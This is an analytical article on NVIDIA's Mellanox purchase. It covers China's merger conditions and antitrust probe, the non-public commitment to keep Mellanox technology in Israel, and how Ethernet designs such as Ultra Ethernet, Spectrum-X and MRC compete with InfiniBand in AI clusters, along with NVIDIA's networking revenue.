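China could review a merger between an American and an Israeli company because Mellanox had sales there. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) took almost a year to review the deal. According to Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025), the companies filed on 24 April 2019, withdrew the filing on 9 February 2020 and filed again three days later. At the time, Chinese law limited a review to 180 days, and companies often refiled to give the regulator more time.

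SAMR was concerned about nearly the same products as the Commission. Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia's $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020) lists them as GPUs, network equipment and high-speed Ethernet adapters, in both the Chinese and world markets. But SAMR applied a looser test. Ni Hao's *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查* (2024), in the Global Times, reports that SAMR concluded in its announcement that the merger "has or may have" the effect of restricting competition. The Commission had asked whether harm was likely and would affect a large enough part of the market.

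SAMR approved the merger with seven conditions and published five of them. The published conditions cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and information protection, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026).

1. NVIDIA may not force customers in China to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's network equipment together, or stop them from buying or using either one separately. Customers who buy only one must not get worse prices, service or software functions.
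2. NVIDIA must keep supplying the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The conditions also include a one-year stockpiling right, which would give buyers some protection if supply stopped.
3. NVIDIA's GPUs must keep working with other companies' networks, and Mellanox's networks with other companies' processors.
4. NVIDIA must keep Mellanox's open-source commitments.
5. NVIDIA must protect the confidential information that competitors share with it to make their products compatible.

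Many of SAMR's conditions required NVIDIA to do what the Commission expected it to do anyway. The Commission had relied on open standards, open-source software and NVIDIA's own interests to prevent tying, while SAMR legally prohibited it. The prohibition protected Chinese customers if the Commission's forecasts turned out to be wrong, and otherwise placed little burden on NVIDIA.

The duty to supply, by contrast, addressed a risk that came mainly from the US government. In May 2019, a month after the companies first filed in Beijing, the US restricted American exports to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Chinese regulators had good reason to worry that similar restrictions might apply to Mellanox's products once an American company owned Mellanox.

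The conditions were to last six years. Since April 2026 NVIDIA has had the right to ask SAMR to release it from them.

### The investigation

Starting in 2022, the United States banned the export of NVIDIA's most powerful AI chips to China, including some of the GPUs that NVIDIA was required to supply under China's conditions for the Mellanox purchase.

SAMR opened an investigation on 9 December 2024, suspecting that NVIDIA had broken both China's anti-monopoly law and the terms of the 2020 approval. A week earlier, the US government had announced another round of chip restrictions. *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’* (Lim, 2024) connected the case to Donald Trump's coming return to the presidency.

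On 15 September 2025 SAMR announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had violated both the law and the 2020 decision, and said it would continue investigating, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). SAMR did not say which condition NVIDIA had broken or how.

NVIDIA says the case concerns its compliance with US export controls. heise online's *China* also considered this a possible explanation, citing a Bloomberg report that the approval barred NVIDIA from discriminating against Chinese companies. The article noted that the export ban covers NVIDIA's complete servers, which contain Mellanox's network technology. If NVIDIA is right, it could not have fully met the Chinese condition without breaking US law.

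The timing suggests that Beijing was also using the case as leverage. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) noted that the finding came as American and Chinese officials began a second day of trade talks in Madrid. But SAMR had set the supply condition in 2020, before the chip bans and five years before those talks.

### Keeping the technology in Israel

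The two confidential conditions attracted little attention until December 2026. On 2 December, two US House committees investigating NVIDIA's dealings with China interviewed the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, gave his account of the testimony in a statement the same day (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He said NVIDIA had made "a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" not to bring critical technology to the United States.

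Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the commitment still applied. Reuters could not establish whether the commitment was one of SAMR's two confidential conditions, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), and NVIDIA declined to comment.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed the next day that an agreement existed. *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* (Shalev, 2026) quotes his reply to a Senate committee: "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement." Huang did not give the agreement's terms, but said NVIDIA had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel. He said Mellanox had 2,500 people there at the time of the purchase and NVIDIA now had about 7,000.

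The committees released the transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December. Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) reports that NVIDIA agreed not to move key Mellanox technology from Israel to the United States after Chinese regulators threatened to block the deal. This concession was blacked out in documents from the case. Teter said the Chinese side feared that NVIDIA would "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" and that Chinese customers would lose access to it. Globes' *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (2026), citing CBS News, also describes a promise to keep the technology in Israel.

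Teter's sworn testimony makes Moolenaar's central claim credible. A blacked-out concession to China's merger regulator is very probably part of the two conditions that SAMR withheld. The word "secret" is only partly accurate, because SAMR disclosed in 2020 that the two conditions existed. Moolenaar also described the agreement as one with the Communist Party, but NVIDIA made it with a government regulator.

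China's reasoning is consistent with how American export rules work. They apply to products made in the United States and to foreign products that contain enough American technology or depend on it in certain ways, so a network adapter developed in Israel is more likely to escape them than one developed in California. But this protection was limited, since Washington could extend its rules to more foreign products and could still block the NVIDIA servers that contained Mellanox's technology.

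The promise may have changed little for NVIDIA if, as Huang said, the company wanted to keep the engineers in Israel anyway. But it gave a Chinese regulator some say over where an American company could develop its technology.

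## Ethernet's challenge and NVIDIA's networking business since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies rushed to build clusters for training similar models. InfiniBand was the obvious network to buy because NVIDIA sold 400-gigabit adapters and switches that it had already tested with its own GPUs, and Microsoft's cloud, where OpenAI trained its models, used InfiniBand. NVIDIA's InfiniBand revenue in the quarter to October 2023 was about five times that of a year earlier. The research firm Dell'Oro put InfiniBand's share of AI cluster networks at more than 80% in late 2023.

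Some of the largest buyers were already preparing an alternative. In early 2022, months before ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed with AMD, Broadcom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel to develop an open Ethernet standard for AI and supercomputing, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm et al., 2025). The group announced itself in July 2023 as the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, with Meta, Cisco and Arista among the new members. Most of the founders stood to gain because they sold equipment that competed with NVIDIA's, but Microsoft and Meta were among NVIDIA's biggest customers.

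### Why large buyers wanted Ethernet

InfiniBand customers depended on NVIDIA for prices and delivery dates, while Ethernet customers could buy switches from several companies and run the same software on all of them. The Japanese hosting company SAKURA internet gave this as a reason for choosing Ethernet (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, *SAKURAONE*, 2026). Its cluster has 800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, connected by 24 switches that use Broadcom chips and run SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches. In June 2025 the cluster ranked 49th on the TOP500 and was the only system in the top 100 with a fully open networking stack.

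Cloud companies also ran Ethernet in the rest of their data centres, so they had the engineers and monitoring tools for it. The industry installs hundreds of millions of Ethernet ports a year, which spreads the cost of each new generation of chips over far more sales than InfiniBand ever had.

Cluster size also mattered, because an InfiniBand subnet uses 16-bit addresses, of which 49,151 are available for individual ports. A company planning a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with its own adapter, would have to divide it into several subnets. Ethernet clusters use internet addresses and have no such limit.

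In 2024 Meta described two clusters of 24,576 H100 GPUs each, with 400-gigabit links. One used NVIDIA's InfiniBand, and the other used RoCE on switches from Arista and switches of Meta's own design. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on RoCE and smaller ones on InfiniBand. It said it had tuned both networks to perform equally well on large training jobs.

Meta's result is still the closest to a direct comparison of Ethernet and InfiniBand, though Meta published its conclusion without side-by-side measurements. The result also took a lot of tuning, which a company with fewer network engineers might not have managed. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's 2019 finding that Ethernet could not replace InfiniBand for large-scale AI training.

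### Where RoCE falls short

RoCE inherited InfiniBand's need for packets to arrive in order and without loss. On Ethernet, this normally requires an extension called priority flow control, in which a switch that is running out of buffer space signals its neighbour to pause all traffic of a given class. Like waits for credits in InfiniBand, these pauses can spread from switch to switch and delay unrelated transfers.

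RoCE also uses the available paths unevenly, because hashing keeps every packet of a transfer on one path and large transfers collide.

These problems are hard to fix separately. Sending each packet by a different path would even out the load, but the packets would arrive out of order, and RoCE treats a gap in the sequence as a loss. Eliminating pauses would stop congestion from spreading, but RoCE recovers poorly from the packet losses that would follow. Operators have worked around this by splitting each transfer among several connections and by making senders slow down before pauses become necessary. This slowdown mechanism is hard to tune, and some of the largest operators have turned it off.

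InfiniBand began with much the same weaknesses, but Mellanox had added adaptive routing and adapters that accept out-of-order packets long before 2022, and Ethernet had to catch up.

### Ultra Ethernet, Spectrum-X and MRC

Three newer designs replace RoCE's way of moving data. Ultra Ethernet is the consortium's standard, Spectrum-X is NVIDIA's own Ethernet fabric, and MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection) is a transport protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft developed with AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA. All three spread the packets of one transfer over many paths, and the receiving adapter writes each packet to memory as it arrives.

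| | Ultra Ethernet | Spectrum-X | MRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the path | Sending adapter, indirectly | Switches, after the adapter picks a plane | Sending adapter, exactly |
| When a buffer fills up | Switch may drop packets | Switch pauses the sender | Switch may drop packets |
| Relation to RoCE | New protocol | Keeps RoCE's software interface | Extends RoCE |

In Ultra Ethernet, the adapter varies one number in the header from packet to packet. Ordinary switches include that number in their hash, so the packets spread across the available paths. The adapter can't tell which path a given number will select, and two numbers may select the same path, but such a collision lasts only a packet or so and the switch's buffer can absorb it. The consortium required little of switches so that customers could use the standard with their existing equipment.

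Spectrum-X, which NVIDIA announced in 2023, is closer to modern InfiniBand. It keeps the network lossless and uses adaptive routing, with switches that react to congestion within hundreds of nanoseconds. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) describes a version for 800-gigabit adapters that splits the cluster's network into four separate networks, called planes. Each adapter has a 200-gigabit link to every plane, tracks congestion on each one, and avoids any that is overloaded or broken. Dror Goldenberg, who co-wrote the paper, helped write the Mac drivers for Virginia Tech's InfiniBand supercomputer in 2003.

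MRC leaves almost everything to the adapter. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, explain how it works:

1. When a connection starts, the sending adapter picks a set of paths, typically 128 to 256, divided equally among four or eight planes.
2. It sends each packet by a different path and writes the list of switches along that path into the packet's address. The switches follow the list and make no routing decisions.
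3. A switch with a growing queue marks the packets that pass through it. The receiver reports the marks, and the sender avoids that path for a while.
4. A switch with no room left can cut off a packet's data and forward the header. The receiver then knows at once what to ask for again.
5. If a packet disappears entirely, the sender resends it by another path and stops using the old one until test packets get through.

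Planes also reduce the number of switch levels a network needs. If each switch has k ports, two levels of switches can connect k²/2 machines at full bandwidth and three levels can connect k³/4. A current top-end Ethernet switch has 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second, so three levels reach 65,536 GPUs. The same switch can instead provide 512 ports at 100 gigabits per second, so two levels with eight planes reach 131,072. Araujo and colleagues estimate that this two-level network needs three fifths as many switches and two thirds as many optical parts as a three-level Ethernet network.

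NVIDIA's engineers worked on both Spectrum-X and MRC, but the papers on the two designs differ on whether the network should drop packets. Khashab and colleagues prefer a lossless network, which pauses traffic instead of dropping packets, because once packets arrive out of order, the adapter can't easily tell a lost packet from a late one. They report no sign of "PFC storms", in which pauses spread out of control, in more than two years of running Spectrum-X in the largest AI clusters. Araujo and colleagues turned pauses off, arguing that they work badly with traffic that reaches a switch over hundreds of paths and let one group of transfers hold up another. Both designs run in very large clusters, so either approach evidently works when the rest of the system suits it.

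### What the tests compare

The papers on Spectrum-X and MRC both appeared in May 2026, and both use standard RoCE as their point of comparison. Neither tests InfiniBand.

Khashab and colleagues tested 64 servers with 400-gigabit links, making every pair of GPUs communicate across the top level of switches. With standard RoCE, the median pair reached 300 gigabits per second and some fell to 25. With Spectrum-X, 99% of pairs reached at least 377. In a small training run modelled on the language model DeepSeek-V3, each step took 667 milliseconds on Spectrum-X and 735 on RoCE. When the researchers added heavy traffic from other servers, each step took 668 milliseconds on Spectrum-X and 1,180 on RoCE.

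The comparison favours NVIDIA's product because the RoCE network used the basic method of path selection, whereas operators such as Meta have spent years improving theirs. The 10% gain in the undisturbed run is probably a better guide for a company that gives a whole cluster to one job. The larger gain matters more to cloud companies, whose customers share a network.

The MRC test was fairer to RoCE. Araujo and colleagues used 64 GPUs with AMD adapters and Broadcom switches, and also tried RoCE with each transfer split among 16 connections. In a large all-reduce, RoCE with one connection generally reached about half the possible bandwidth. Splitting the transfer helped considerably, but MRC with a single connection still did better. When they made the adapters discard 0.1% of packets at random, MRC lost little speed on large messages, while RoCE performed poorly. At 1%, RoCE was almost unusable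 and MRC reached about a third of the intended rate.

RoCE did better in an all-to-all exchange of large messages, where a packet loss rate of 0.1% hardly slowed it because other transfers continued while one waited for a resend.

Production experience is more persuasive than these small tests. During an OpenAI training run on 75,000 GPUs, four upper-level switches needed rebooting. In the case the paper describes in detail, the switch stopped forwarding packets and the job slowed briefly, then returned to nearly full speed. Rebooting the switch did not affect the job. In another run, on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part repeatedly cut the links to four servers. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute, but the job did not crash. Such failures are routine in a cluster with hundreds of thousands of cables, and with older protocols they could stop the whole job.

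InfiniBand probably still has the lower latency. MRC took 5.1 microseconds to deliver a two-byte message between nearby adapters and 6.5 across the upper switches, while Roitman gives a figure of 1 to 2 for InfiniBand. Results from Bonato and colleagues suggest that such a small difference should seldom matter in training. Khashab and colleagues warn that faster links make training more sensitive to delay, but their main concern is queues, which can add about 20 microseconds.

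### NVIDIA's networking revenue

NVIDIA has gained from the move to Ethernet as well as from InfiniBand. The table shows its networking revenue by fiscal year (ending in late January) and for the quarter covered by Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*.

| Period | Networking ($ billion) | All data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Networking share |
|---|---|---|---|
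| Fiscal 2023 | 3.7 | 15.0 | 25% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 8.6 | 47.5 | 18% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 13.0 | 115.2 | 11% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 8.2 | 51.2 | 16% |

Networking sales grew quickly throughout, but GPU sales grew faster until 2025. The recovery in networking's share coincided with NVIDIA's move to selling whole racks, in which NVLink switches connect 72 GPUs. These figures combine NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet, and NVIDIA did not publish a full split.

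In August 2025 NVIDIA told investors that Spectrum-X was bringing in more than $10 billion a year. Networking revenue that quarter was about $7.3 billion, equivalent to $29 billion a year, so Spectrum-X made up at least a third. NVIDIA also said that InfiniBand revenue had nearly doubled in three months as customers adopted the 800-gigabit generation, although Dell'Oro expected Ethernet to overtake InfiniBand in AI clusters.

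Globes' *Mellanox makes Nvidia world's biggest communications co* (2026) put NVIDIA's networking revenue in May 2026 at an annual rate of $40 billion, with growth of more than 200%. These two figures conflict, because networking revenue was about $5 billion in the quarter to April 2025, and growth of 200% would bring it to $15 billion a quarter, or $60 billion a year.

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. If networking still made up 16% of that, it brought in about $17 billion, twice as much as a year earlier.

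Dion Harris, a senior director at NVIDIA, told Globes that NVIDIA was "the largest network provider in the world". That may well be true by revenue, but that revenue includes NVLink switches, which customers buy as part of NVIDIA's racks. NVIDIA has a more modest position in the open market for Ethernet switches, where the research firm IDC put its sales at $2.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a share of 21.5%. That must be its share of the market for data-centre switches, which was worth about $10 billion. Its share of the whole Ethernet switch market, worth $15.4 billion, was about 14%.

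Ethernet switches thus accounted for at most about a fifth of NVIDIA's networking revenue, even using the lower of the two revenue totals implied by Globes. The rest came from adapters, cables, InfiniBand and NVLink.

### How far customers are locked in

A customer that chooses InfiniBand still has to buy its switches and adapters from NVIDIA. Many ConnectX adapters can run either InfiniBand or Ethernet, which makes it easier to switch to Ethernet later. The customer could keep those adapters, but would have to replace the switches, retrain its staff and give up SHARP. A customer planning a new cluster does not face these obstacles.

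NVLink is harder for customers to replace, because companies that buy NVIDIA's rack-scale systems get its scale-up network with the GPUs and cannot swap it for a competitor's. NVIDIA has begun to open NVLink to other companies' processors through its NVLink Fusion programme. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, is using it for custom AI chips, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. NVLink Fusion gives customers more choice of processor but keeps them on NVIDIA's network.

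Spectrum-X's switches and adapters are designed together, so a customer who replaces either may lose some performance. The switches send packets by different paths because the adapters can handle packets that arrive out of order, and the adapters' congestion control relies on how the switches mark packets. Software is less of an obstacle to leaving at this level. Spectrum-X appears to programs as an ordinary RoCE device, so training software needs no changes to use it and should need none if the customer leaves.

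Buying everything from one company also saves time. Idle GPUs are very expensive, and finding faults in a network built from several suppliers' products can take weeks. Khashab and colleagues note that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, brought its Colossus cluster, which uses Spectrum-X, to full capacity in four months, whereas ordinary cloud data centres take one to two years. The largest cloud companies can integrate different suppliers' products themselves, but they are only part of the market. In the quarter to July 2026, they accounted for $48.7 billion of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, while $40.3 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises (Fortune, 2026).

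NVIDIA answers its critics by pointing out that Spectrum-X uses standard Ethernet protocols, supports RoCE and runs several network operating systems. *Nvidia’s AI networking moat is real* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), by the analysts Dave Vellante and Bob Laliberte, finds some substance in this but argues that it does not settle the question. Openness has to be judged for the whole system, it argues, because NVIDIA's advantage comes from combining GPUs, networks, software, racks and cooling. This seems right, because standard protocols let a customer replace one part without ensuring that the replacement works as well.

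Several large customers have nevertheless kept NVIDIA's GPUs and used other companies' networks. Amazon has long connected the NVIDIA GPUs in its cloud with adapters of its own design. It remains a major customer, and NVIDIA announced in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon would deploy another 2 million GPUs. One of the production clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe uses both NVIDIA and Broadcom switches. They also ran MRC on a 16-GPU test system with NVIDIA GPUs and Broadcom adapters and switch chips. The MRC specification is open to anyone, and adapters from NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom support it.

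NVIDIA often supplies the network adapters even when another company supplies the switches. SAKURA internet's cluster has Broadcom chips in its switches but ten NVIDIA adapters in every server, and OpenAI's production run on 50,000 GPUs also used NVIDIA's adapters. Customers move toward NVIDIA as well as away from it. Meta helped found the Ultra Ethernet Consortium and trained its largest Llama 3 model on other companies' switches, but in November 2026 NVIDIA announced that Meta planned to expand its use of Spectrum-X.
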